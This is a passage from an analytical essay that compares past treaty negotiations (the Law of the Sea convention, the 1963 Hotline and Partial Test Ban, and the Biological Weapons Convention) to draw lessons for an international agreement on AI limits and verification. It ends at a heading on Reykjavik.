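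Because the convention banned reservations, Washington could not accept the rest of it and leave out Part XI. Many other industrial states also hesitated to ratify because, according to Lewis, they considered the mining rules too restrictive and unfavourable to market economies. The convention took almost eleven years to get the sixty ratifications it needed.

In 1990 the UN Secretary-General opened informal consultations on the mining rules. The consultations took fifteen meetings, and on 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote Part XI in terms the industrial states could accept. Among other things, it dropped the compulsory transfer of technology. The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994. The new agreement applied provisionally from the same day and entered fully into force on 28 July 1996.

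Guyana supplied the sixtieth ratification in November 1993, so the convention was due to take effect twelve months later with or without a new agreement. This suggests that Lewis slightly overstates the role of the 1994 agreement in writing that it finally allowed the convention to enter into force. Some governments may have ratified because the consultations were going well, but the main effect of the rewriting was to bring in the industrial states. Without them, the convention would have started as a treaty mostly among developing countries.

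### What the package added and what it delayed

The twelve-mile limit was already becoming the general rule before the conference met, but transit passage was not. Countries along the straits had no reason to grant transit passage without getting something in return, and the naval powers had no reason to recognise the twelve-mile limit without it. The evidence that linking issues helped is therefore strong for navigation and coastal waters.

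It is less clear that seabed mining had to be in the same treaty. Without it, a convention might have been in force by the mid-1980s. But Treves explains that each party had to see enough in the whole to outweigh the provisions it disliked. Many developing countries bordered no important strait and some had no coast, so a share in the seabed may have been their main reason to support the rest. Nobody can say whether 130 states would have voted for a convention without seabed mining.

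The long wait for ratifications also did less harm than one might expect, because governments followed much of the convention anyway. Tommy Koh, the conference's last president, notes in *Peace at Sea* (2016) that the United States recognises the convention as customary international law. Customary law consists of rules that states follow consistently because they accept them as law, and it can bind a state that hasn't signed the treaty. Treves thinks one can presume that the convention's provisions correspond to custom, except those that set up institutions.

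The Convention's institutions had to wait until it entered into force, because customary law cannot create a tribunal or a seabed authority, or oblige a state to go before a judge. These are likely to be the parts of a treaty that matter most for limits on AI. Customary rules grow out of conduct that other governments can see, such as a navy respecting a twelve-mile limit. AI development is mostly hidden, so a limit on self-copying systems would probably need inspectors from the start, and inspectors need a treaty in force.

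Customary law also weakened the package as a bargaining tool, because the United States could refuse the mining rules and still claim the navigation rights. But the package helped make those rights customary, because nine years of bargaining had given every government the same text to follow. States now judge each other's conduct by that text, even when one of them has not joined the convention.

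The separate conventions of 1958 also helped. The International Law Commission notes that a number of articles in the 1982 convention are based on them. Its negotiators could therefore reuse rules that states had already agreed on and spend more time on the rest.

### The high seas biodiversity agreement of 2023

Governments used the package approach again to protect marine life in waters beyond any country's control. *Four Treaties in One* (Bodansky, 2024) describes two camps. The European Union, Australia, New Zealand and others wanted protected areas at sea and rules on assessing environmental damage. Developing countries wanted a share of the benefits from marine genetic resources, such as genes that might lead to new medicines, and help with training and technology. In 2011 a UN working group agreed to negotiate all four topics together.

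Negotiating an agreement to fill gaps in the package took another twelve years, with four in a working group, two in a preparatory committee and six in a full conference. Several countries, including the United States, Russia and Japan, argued well into the process that existing agreements were enough. The final session ended with thirty-six hours of continuous negotiation. States adopted the agreement in June 2023, and it entered into force in January 2026. By comparison, the Global Call for AI Red Lines gave governments about fifteen months to reach an agreement.

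Bodansky believes that negotiators could agree only because they combined the four topics. The two camps' aims make this plausible, but nobody had first tried to negotiate four separate global treaties, so there is no failure like that of 1960 to compare with the combined negotiations.

The package still did not settle whether genetic resources should count as common heritage, which was its most contentious question. Developing countries wanted them to, while developed countries insisted on the freedom of the high seas. The text lists both principles and leaves many details to later meetings of the parties. Governments that wanted to protect the authority of existing fisheries and shipping bodies mostly succeeded. The forums already working on AI might resist a single treaty in the same way.

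### Paul Nemitz's case for the Law of the Sea as a model for AI

Paul Nemitz, then a principal adviser at the European Commission, argues in *Paul Nemitz speech at the AI International Accord Roundtable* that an AI accord should be modelled on the Law of the Sea, for three reasons. The convention is the UN's biggest binding agreement, and he thinks a global AI accord will work only if as many countries as possible join. It set binding rules for a largely unexplored space, because states understood that they needed common rules before exploitation led to conflict. It also created a court and a system for settling disputes, which he says works fairly well. He concludes that governments should aim for binding rules on AI and stop repeating voluntary principles.

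Nemitz's point about the frontier fits the history badly. States had been sailing and fishing for centuries and knew what they stood to gain or lose. The conference reached rules on those subjects that have lasted. Deep seabed mining was the real frontier, and agreement broke down there, so negotiators had to start again. Nemitz might reply that the principle of common heritage survived. But the terms that put it into practice did not survive intact, and a red line consists largely of such terms.

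The convention is also very hard to change. Treves calls its amendment procedures extremely difficult to apply, and Lewis thinks states are highly unlikely to renegotiate it, since what one state considered an improvement would look to another like undoing the bargain. Governments have updated it through further agreements, such as the one on biodiversity. The difficulty of amendment may be tolerable for a rule on the width of a coastal zone, but a definition of dangerous AI could be out of date before sixty states had ratified the treaty containing it.

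Later in 2021, Nemitz described the larger obstacle in *Paul Nemitz speaking at the Boston Global Forum*, calling the "willingness and ability to agree on rules" the scarcest resource of the day (Nemitz, 2021). States at the Law of the Sea conference were more willing to agree, partly because so many of them could obstruct one another. Countries along the Strait of Malacca could interfere with shipping between the Pacific and Indian Oceans, and the naval powers could sail through without asking. Both sides had something to gain from a settled rule.

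In AI, far fewer states have something to trade. The United States and China are home to the leading developers, so most other governments would be bargaining for their restraint. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control important steps in making advanced chips, but Taiwan is not a UN member and would have no seat at a UN conference. The European Union and India can offer or refuse access to large markets. Unlike a country that controls a strait, most other countries would have a vote and little else that Washington or Beijing needs.

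As more countries claimed wider waters, delay gave the naval powers a growing reason to make concessions to get a settlement. The American government, by contrast, may well believe that delay on AI does it no harm, or even helps, as long as its companies stay ahead. It would have more reason to bargain if it came to fear China's systems, or an accident with its own, more than it feared limits on its companies.

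A ban on reservations would therefore probably keep the United States out of a broad AI treaty, at least at first. The Law of the Sea Convention's ban worked well for governments that wanted most of the package, but it led the United States to reject the whole convention over one part. China might likewise reject an AI treaty over inspections. A country that stayed out would still benefit when others kept dangerous systems under control, much as the United States enjoys navigation rights under a convention it never joined. But members can withhold other benefits from outsiders, such as access to chips or markets.

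Allowing reservations to everything would be no better, because the United States or China could then opt out of the limits that matter most. Negotiators could forbid reservations to the red lines themselves and allow them on side issues such as funding or research cooperation. They could also require both countries to ratify the treaty before it took effect, whereas the Law of the Sea Convention required ratification by any sixty states. Either country could then block the treaty, but neither would have to restrain itself while the other remained free.

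Above all, they would have to deal with the leading powers' objections before the vote. The majority won the 1982 vote by 130 to 4 but had to accept rewritten mining rules twelve years later. Even with the new rules, the United States has not joined. President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in 1994, and the Senate has still not approved it.

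## The 1963 Hotline and Partial Test Ban agreements and what followed them

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union took two small items on nuclear weapons out of disarmament plans that had been stuck for years and signed each one separately, whereas the Law of the Sea conference tied nearly every ocean issue together. The Hotline memorandum of June set up a telegraph link between Washington and Moscow. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August, which Britain also signed, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

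Several larger arms control treaties followed within ten years, which fits the trust-building claim. But all three governments kept testing underground into the 1990s, which fits the pressure-relief claim.

### Disarmament packages that failed, 1946–1961

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority own or control all atomic work that could lead to a bomb. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the United States to disarm before any controls began. Neither side would go first, and the talks ended in deadlock.

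In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed ending nuclear tests as part of a plan to cut conventional forces and eliminate nuclear weapons, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history of the talks on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Later that year it offered a test ban on its own. For the next three years, the United States, Britain and France refused to stop testing without progress on other measures, such as an end to the production of bomb material. In August 1957 the United States offered what Delcoigne (1973), in *The Test Ban Treaty*, calls a package deal, which combined an end to testing and weapons production with smaller stockpiles and limits on conventional forces, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

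Washington and London dropped the condition in January 1959. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, shows that President Eisenhower wanted any breakdown in the talks to be over inspection, which he considered the central issue. In June 1961 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, reversed the Soviet position and told President Kennedy that a test ban must be part of "general and complete disarmament", the abolition of nearly all national armed forces. Five months later he again offered a separate ban, this time without any controls.

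So each government, at different times, insisted on a package when the other was willing to discuss a test ban separately. The added issues were at least as hard to settle as the test ban, and they mostly added ways for the talks to fail.

### The dispute over inspections

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a comprehensive test ban. They proposed at least 170 control posts on land and ten on ships. They thought this network would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site to tell the two apart.

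The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over inspections. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed number of visits a year, which would remove the need to vote on each one. The two sides then argued about the number. The figures below come from TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* and from Burr and Montford.

| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
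| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five visits a year if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. That narrowed the gap to as little as two visits a year, which seems small enough for negotiators to have reached a compromise.

The two sides failed to agree on inspections partly because they disputed more than the number. They also disagreed about who would inspect, how large an area inspectors could search and what would justify a visit. At talks in New York in January 1963, the Western delegations tried to get better inspections by accepting fewer of them. The Soviet delegation would discuss only the number, according to *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* by James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at that agency. Goodby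 writes that Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had already said in private that three inspections would be enough. Khrushchev had taken a political risk at home to offer three, and then Washington asked for more. Goodby also thinks the Senate would never have approved so few inspections after the government had recently asked for twenty.

Inspections also posed a problem for Moscow that no compromise on their number could solve. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly because they would put qualified observers inside a closed society. If both men meant what they said, Moscow found inspections unacceptable for one of the same reasons Washington wanted them.

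A scientific mistake made the dispute worse. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that new data indicated many more earthquakes would be hard to distinguish from explosions, which implied more inspections. The Air Force had overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that no one established the error for several years.

The talks came closest to a comprehensive ban in the spring of 1960. The negotiators agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, and to suspend those for a time. They left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

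### From the Cuban crisis to the Moscow treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. On 12 December an American paper proposed several ways to lower the risk of war, including a direct communications link, and said that governments could adopt them together or separately. Both governments had suggested such a link earlier that year, but FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* notes that they had put it in their plans for general disarmament, and that the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its plan. The main change after the crisis was therefore that the link was separated from general disarmament.

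A week later, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year, and the failed New York talks followed. British prime minister Harold Macmillan urged Kennedy to try again. He also wanted an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons to other countries, as did Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state. On 28 March 1963 Kennedy replied that he disliked "tying one difficult problem to another lest neither one be solved". In April he and Macmillan sent Khrushchev a letter that mentioned both aims but proposed sending envoys to Moscow to discuss the test ban. Khrushchev accepted on 8 May, with many complaints.

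Kennedy announced the talks in a speech at American University on 10 June and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He was still asking for a comprehensive treaty, as TIME's *Foreign Relations* reported that month. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech. On 20 June American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed the Hotline memorandum.

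On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Unlike earlier Soviet proposals of this kind, this one did not require a halt to underground tests while talks continued. The envoys met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days, working from a draft the United States and Britain had put forward the previous August. The Soviet side tried to link the test ban to a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but the Western envoys gave that idea only token support. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

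### What the two agreements required

The Hotline memorandum was purely a confidence-building measure. The text in Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) describes the link as "for use in time of emergency". Each government had to keep its end running at all times and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send a message in a crisis or answer one. An annex specified the route, the equipment and who would pay for what, with one telegraph circuit and a radio circuit as a backup.

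Under the Partial Test Ban, each party promised not to set off any nuclear explosion in the three environments, whether for weapons or peaceful purposes such as digging canals. Underground explosions remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. A party could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. In the preamble, which NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) reproduces, the three governments still named general and complete disarmament as their principal aim. They also said they would keep negotiating towards an end to all tests, but set no deadline.

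Negotiators removed the need for on-site inspections by leaving out underground tests, the only ones that required them, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Explosions in the air release radioactive particles, sound waves and electromagnetic signals that instruments in other countries can detect, and both governments thought their existing equipment could also monitor space and the oceans.

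The exemption also weakened the motive to cheat, as Frank Barnaby, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, pointed out in a 1973 essay published alongside Delcoigne's. A secret test in the atmosphere would be expensive and hard to hide, and a government could learn most of what it needed from a legal test underground. The treaty could therefore work without inspectors, but for the same reason it did little to slow weapons development. Governments could similarly agree on AI limits that cover only visible conduct, but these would probably not cover the training of dangerous systems inside data centres.

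### Whether it took the Cuban crisis

Chris McGuire, who led work on AI policy towards China at the US National Security Council under President Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American–Russian nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" until the Cuban Missile Crisis. He offers this as one reason why China, which never had such a scare, distrusts arms control.

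The testing moratorium is the best evidence against him. From November 1958 until September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted no nuclear tests, even underground, which was a stricter limit than the one they accepted in 1963. But the moratorium rested on separate, conditional public statements. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, and the Soviet Union later resumed testing two days after saying it would.

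In the legally binding Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allowed one another's observers to go anywhere on the continent at any time. The Soviet Union evidently could accept on-site inspection where it had nothing to hide. McGuire could answer that the treaty was multilateral and covered a continent where neither superpower kept weapons. His claim is right if a substantive result means a signed American–Soviet agreement on nuclear arms, but not if it includes any restraint that came with negotiations.

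The earlier talks also produced much of what the governments signed in 1963. Washington and Moscow had both proposed a hotline before the Cuban missile crisis, and the test ban treaty's text was nearly a year old when they signed it. Michael Wright, a British delegate in Geneva, concluded that negotiators should narrow their differences in advance because a shock like Cuba would come sooner or later.

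The Cuban missile crisis seems to have made Khrushchev more willing to accept a partial ban, which his government had repeatedly rejected. But he took another eight months to accept one, and in late April Goodby's colleagues at the State Department still doubted that he would. By the time he did, his quarrel with China was also reaching its peak, and Averell Harriman, the American envoy, believed that he wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing.

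An article in The New York Review of Books suggests that a shortage of resources for defence, space and consumer goods led the Soviet Union first to put missiles in Cuba, as a cheap way to close the gap with the United States, and later to accept a test ban. If so, the missile crisis explains less about the ban than the order of events implies. The crisis probably did speed up agreement, since most of the people who took part thought so.

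### The case for trust-building

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a way out of this kind of deadlock the year before, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) sets out the steps. One government makes a conciliatory move without waiting for a deal. The move has to be small and reversible enough to be safe, but clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds with a comparable move, the first government makes a bigger one. If not, it can take the first move back without losing much.

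Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and his halt to atmospheric testing fits the method well. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt and accepted a partial ban three weeks later. In the months after the treaty, each side announced cuts in bomb material production and military spending, and pulled some troops back in Central Europe, as Russia Matters recounts. They did this without negotiating the details. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed the episode in his article "The Kennedy Experiment".

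Khrushchev had accepted the Moscow talks a month before the speech, so the speech may explain why he moved to a partial ban but not why he agreed to talk. The halt was also a fairly easy concession, since the United States had just taken part in the busiest year of testing ever and could keep testing underground.

There is little evidence, beyond the order of the two signings, that the Hotline agreement led to the test ban. When diplomats signed the Hotline memorandum, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that larger measures would follow. The test ban followed within seven weeks. But the Moscow talks had already been scheduled when the memorandum was signed, and Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev negotiated through letters and envoys. The Hotline began working only on 30 August, after the treaty was signed.

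The hotline was still useful for its intended purpose. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the two governments used it again during the 1973 war.

Stronger evidence for trust-building comes from the treaties that followed the test ban:

- the Outer Space Treaty and a treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America, in 1967
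- the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them
- a ban on putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, in 1971
- the SALT agreements of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missiles and missile defences

Delcoigne saw these as one continuing process that began in 1963. The link is clearest for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties to the test ban had promised not to encourage or take part in other countries' prohibited tests, and the 1968 treaty turned this into a stronger promise not to help them build weapons. Barnaby criticised the test ban but doubted that governments would have negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty without it. However, Rusk was already working on such an agreement in early 1963, and many non-nuclear states wanted one because they feared their neighbours.

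The space and seabed treaties required the two powers to give up little that they wanted. SALT limited weapons they relied on, but it came nine years after the 1963 agreements, when both countries had changed leaders. The SALT delegations also set up the working group that modernised the Hotline in 1971, so the harder negotiation helped to improve the easier agreement.

### The case for pressure relief

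Much of the public demand for a test ban came from fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after a nuclear explosion. In 1954 an American test at Bikini, in the Pacific, was almost twice as powerful as expected and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The UN General Assembly later passed a dozen resolutions on testing, and the delegates in Geneva received tens of thousands of letters.

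By 1970 the amount of radioactive strontium falling to earth was 5% of the 1963 level. This was a large benefit. Burr and Montford cite an American government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But the drop in fallout also removed the danger that had made ordinary people care about testing. Wright wrote in 1973 that the impulse towards international control of nuclear weapons had weakened. Mass campaigns against the bomb did lose support in the mid-1960s, although by then activists were also turning their attention to the Vietnam War.

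For a few months, the treaty seems to have increased public demand for further agreements, which the government resisted. According to Etzioni, the exchange of concessions stalled in the autumn of 1963 partly because the Kennedy administration thought people had begun to expect too many more agreements. West Germany was also objecting, and an election was approaching.

Barnaby's count of known nuclear explosions shows what happened to testing.

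| Country | Atmosphere, 1945 to August 1963 | Underground or under water, 1945 to August 1963 | Atmosphere, August 1963 to July 1973 | Underground or under water, August 1963 to July 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 193 | 111 | 0 | 261 |
| Soviet Union | 161 | 3 | 0 | 121 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 4 | 4 | 29 | 9 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 379 | 120 | 43 | 394 |

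The three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China, which never joined, carried out all 43 atmospheric tests that followed. The total number of tests of all kinds barely fell, from 499 in the eighteen years before the treaty to 437 in the ten years after it. The American average rose from about 17 tests a year to 26, and the Soviet average from about 9 to 12. The earlier averages are a little low because they include the moratorium. Testing after the treaty was also well below the level of 1962, when there were at least 133 tests. More recent counts are higher, partly because governments have since disclosed more tests. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 tests up to 2018, more than two-thirds of them after the treaty.

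The assurances Kennedy gave to win Senate approval help to explain why underground testing grew. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, feared that the treaty would produce "euphoria" and make the country less vigilant. They supported it on four conditions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* quotes in full. The government had to run "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, maintain modern weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and improve its ability to detect violations. Kennedy assured Senate leaders in a letter of 10 September that he would meet all four.

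The last condition made a comprehensive ban easier to verify later, but the first two worked against such a ban by sustaining a large programme whose staff and weapons designs depended on testing. In 1971 a Pentagon official said the underground tests had made two new American missiles far more effective than they could otherwise have been. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop nuclear arms by making underground testing routine.

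Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban nearly stopped after 1963. Barnaby found that the governments held no substantial talks on underground tests in the following decade. They still cited inspection as the obstacle, although seismologists had become much better at telling explosions from earthquakes. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground weapons tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the agreement until 1990.

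Countries agreed on a comprehensive ban only after the Cold War. Congress suspended American tests in 1992, and in 1996 all five main nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and it is still not in force.

### What could have happened instead

The partial ban almost certainly did not prevent a comprehensive one, because a comprehensive ban was not achievable in 1963. The Joint Chiefs had declared in April that any treaty that did not allow some testing was against the national interest. Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections, and the Senate would probably not have accepted so few. The near-agreement of 1960 was more promising, but the U-2 affair ended it three years before anyone signed the partial ban.

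Campaigners who held out for a comprehensive ban would have risked more years of fallout, and might have lost their public support anyway. A comprehensive ban might have been possible some years later, when better instruments had weakened the case for inspections, and public anger might have forced the great powers to agree to one if they had still been testing in the open air. But they could have escaped that anger without any treaty by moving their tests underground. Kennedy had already stopped atmospheric tests by June 1963, and in May a group of 34 senators had proposed doing so even if Moscow rejected a partial ban. France moved its tests underground after 1974 and never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

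This weakens the pressure-relief claim as an argument against signing, but it does not excuse the treaty's terms. Negotiators in 1960 had been willing to ban larger underground tests, and a similar size limit in 1963 would have restrained both powers much sooner than the 1974 limit did. The Joint Chiefs would have resisted it, but nobody seems to have tested how strong their resistance would have been.

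The demand for a comprehensive ban may also have helped produce the partial one. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed drafts of both treaties on the same day and said they preferred the comprehensive one. Goodby recalls that the British thought a partial ban would become negotiable only if the public and the Soviet government saw a comprehensive ban as a realistic goal. Once the partial ban was in force, supporters of a comprehensive ban had much less to bargain with.

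Parties that wanted to extend the Partial Test Ban Treaty to underground tests had one legal route, because a third of the parties could call a conference to amend it. Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed this amendment in 1988. Enough other countries supported them, and the conference met in January 1991. But each of the treaty's three original parties could veto amendments, and the United States made clear that it would do so.

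## Splitting an issue from a package: biological weapons in 1971 and intermediate-range missiles in 1987

The Partial Test Ban became possible when negotiators left out underground tests. Twice more during the Cold War, governments took one issue out of a package to settle it separately. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons without banning chemical ones, and a chemical ban followed more than twenty years later. In 1987 it agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles without any new limit on missile defences, and a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons followed in less than four years.

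### Britain's proposal to ban biological weapons first

Biological weapons spread disease, while chemical weapons are poisons such as mustard gas and nerve agents. Diplomats had dealt with the two together since the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned their use in war but let countries keep making and storing them. In 1962 the American and Soviet plans for general and complete disarmament both included eliminating both kinds of weapon, but neither plan was adopted. Researchers also grouped them together. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute set out in the 1960s to study biological weapons but soon added chemical ones. The preface to its *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971) says the staff found it impossible to discuss one without the other.

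In August 1968 Britain gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a working paper that proposed dealing with biological weapons first. It submitted a draft convention on 10 July 1969 (Hansard, 1969). According to another exchange in Hansard, the government thought that it would make more progress by treating biological and chemical weapons separately, and that biological weapons were perhaps more urgent. Countries that accepted the draft would also promise to keep negotiating about chemical weapons.

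Britain did not claim that the ban could be verified. A defender of the draft told the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, in a letter now in the Meselson Archive, that an unverified ban was better than none. The draft did include a procedure for investigating complaints, and the writer said the non-aligned countries, those outside both Cold War blocs, had received this procedure rather well.

The United States backed Britain for reasons given in the official history that accompanies the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale in the First World War. Many countries kept stocks to deter or respond to an attack, and would be reluctant to give them up without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. Biological weapons presented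 fewer such problems, and the United States saw no reason to delay the easier ban.

In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a single convention covering both chemical and biological weapons. Their representative pointed out that the Geneva Protocol and UN resolutions had always treated the two together, and warned that a separate biological convention might intensify the chemical arms race. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that many non-aligned countries also opposed the separation. These countries worried that a government that had signed the biological ban might feel less need to deal with chemical weapons, which is a form of the pressure-relief claim.

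Two months later President Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally and ordered the Pentagon to plan how to dispose of its stocks. Canada, Sweden and Britain then declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. Nixon's decision helped the British proposal, but it also showed that other governments could not expect much in return for agreeing to a biological ban. A government willing to disarm alone was unlikely to make a large concession on chemical weapons just to get others to follow.

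### The Soviet change of position

Talks in 1970 produced no agreement. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The same day, *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* told Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger that the draft looked very similar to the British one.

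The Soviet ambassador had earlier hinted that Moscow might change its position once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, which it had signed in 1925. Guhin thought the Soviet government now assumed ratification was fairly near. If he was right, Moscow had replaced its demand for a full ban on chemical weapons with a much easier condition.

But the United States did not ratify the Protocol until January 1975, because of a dispute over whether it covered tear gas and herbicides. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held up the biological convention until it had settled that question, so the two subjects diplomats had separated in Geneva became linked again in Washington. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on the same day in December 1974.

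The American and Soviet delegations submitted identical texts on 5 August 1971. These drew more on the Soviet draft than the British one, and omitted a provision for the UN Secretary-General to investigate automatically when a country complained of a biological attack. Britain refused that month to sponsor the American-Soviet draft, according to a newspaper headline listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. In November, according to Hansard (1971), a member of the British parliament asked whether the government would try to restore the provision.

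The UN General Assembly commended the convention in December by 110 votes to none. France abstained because it considered the controls inadequate and feared that the convention might weaken the existing rule against using chemical weapons. China, which had taken no part in the talks, later called the convention a "sham" and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons.

### A biological ban without inspectors

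The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They had nine months to destroy any they held. The convention gives no one the right to inspect laboratories, but a party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

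Article IX committed the parties to continue negotiations "in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on a chemical weapons ban. Article XII provided for a conference after five years to review, among other things, the progress of those negotiations. But the convention set no deadline for finishing them and no penalty for failing.

In January 1976 the heads of all American federal departments and agencies certified to the president that their organisations were complying with the treaty. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, partly in institutes that supposedly did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme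 in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another's experts visit their sites. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes David Kelly, a British expert who took part, as saying the arrangement had "provided evidence of Soviet non-compliance from 1975 to 1991". Opponents of an AI agreement with China now cite this history.

The parties have since tried to add the checks that the negotiators left out. They agreed on data exchanges in 1986, set up an expert group on verification in 1991 and began work on a binding instrument in 1995. The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, and the effort collapsed. A ban on biological weapons is also inherently hard to verify. NTI points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make them, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive. Anyone verifying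 a ban on dangerous AI models would face similar problems, because the same computers can train harmless and dangerous systems, and a developer can delete or move a model quickly.

### Whether the split delayed the chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention, and entered into force in 1997. It bans making or owning chemical weapons and requires parties to destroy existing stocks. A permanent organisation in The Hague inspects military sites and chemical plants, and any party can request a short-notice inspection of another.

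The long wait is weaker support for the Soviet warning than it seems. Diplomats had been trying since the 1930s to ban production and stockpiling, and for most of that time they had treated the two kinds of weapon together without banning possession of either. The reasons Washington gave in 1969 still applied after the split: armies wanted chemical weapons as a deterrent, and governments would not give them up without a way to check on their rivals. A joint treaty would have had to overcome the same objections, which would have delayed the biological ban too.

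Governments also kept asking for a chemical ban. The Soviet Union and its allies proposed one in March 1972, before the biological convention opened for signature. Washington and Moscow held their own talks between 1976 and 1980, but both still had chemical arsenals in the early 1980s, according to Pearson's *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions*. Repeated demands from countries without large stocks did little to change that.

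The chemical weapons talks moved forward in the 1980s for reasons largely unrelated to the earlier split. Iraq used poison gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, which made the danger hard to ignore. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle of mandatory short-notice inspections, and in 1990 it and the United States agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons.

The biological convention also did not clearly set off a chemical arms race. The United States made no new lethal chemical weapons between 1969 and 1987. The Soviet Union kept adding to its stocks, but it is hard to see why the convention would have caused this when Moscow was violating it.

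The split therefore probably did little to delay the chemical ban, though it may be why the biological ban has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention's controls cover two biological toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. If governments had still been negotiating over biological weapons in 1992, when Soviet cheating was coming to light, they might have agreed to extend inspections to more of the biological field. But waiting would have meant twenty more years with no legal ban on possession, and the Soviet programme would hardly have been smaller without a ban.

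### The package at Reykjavik

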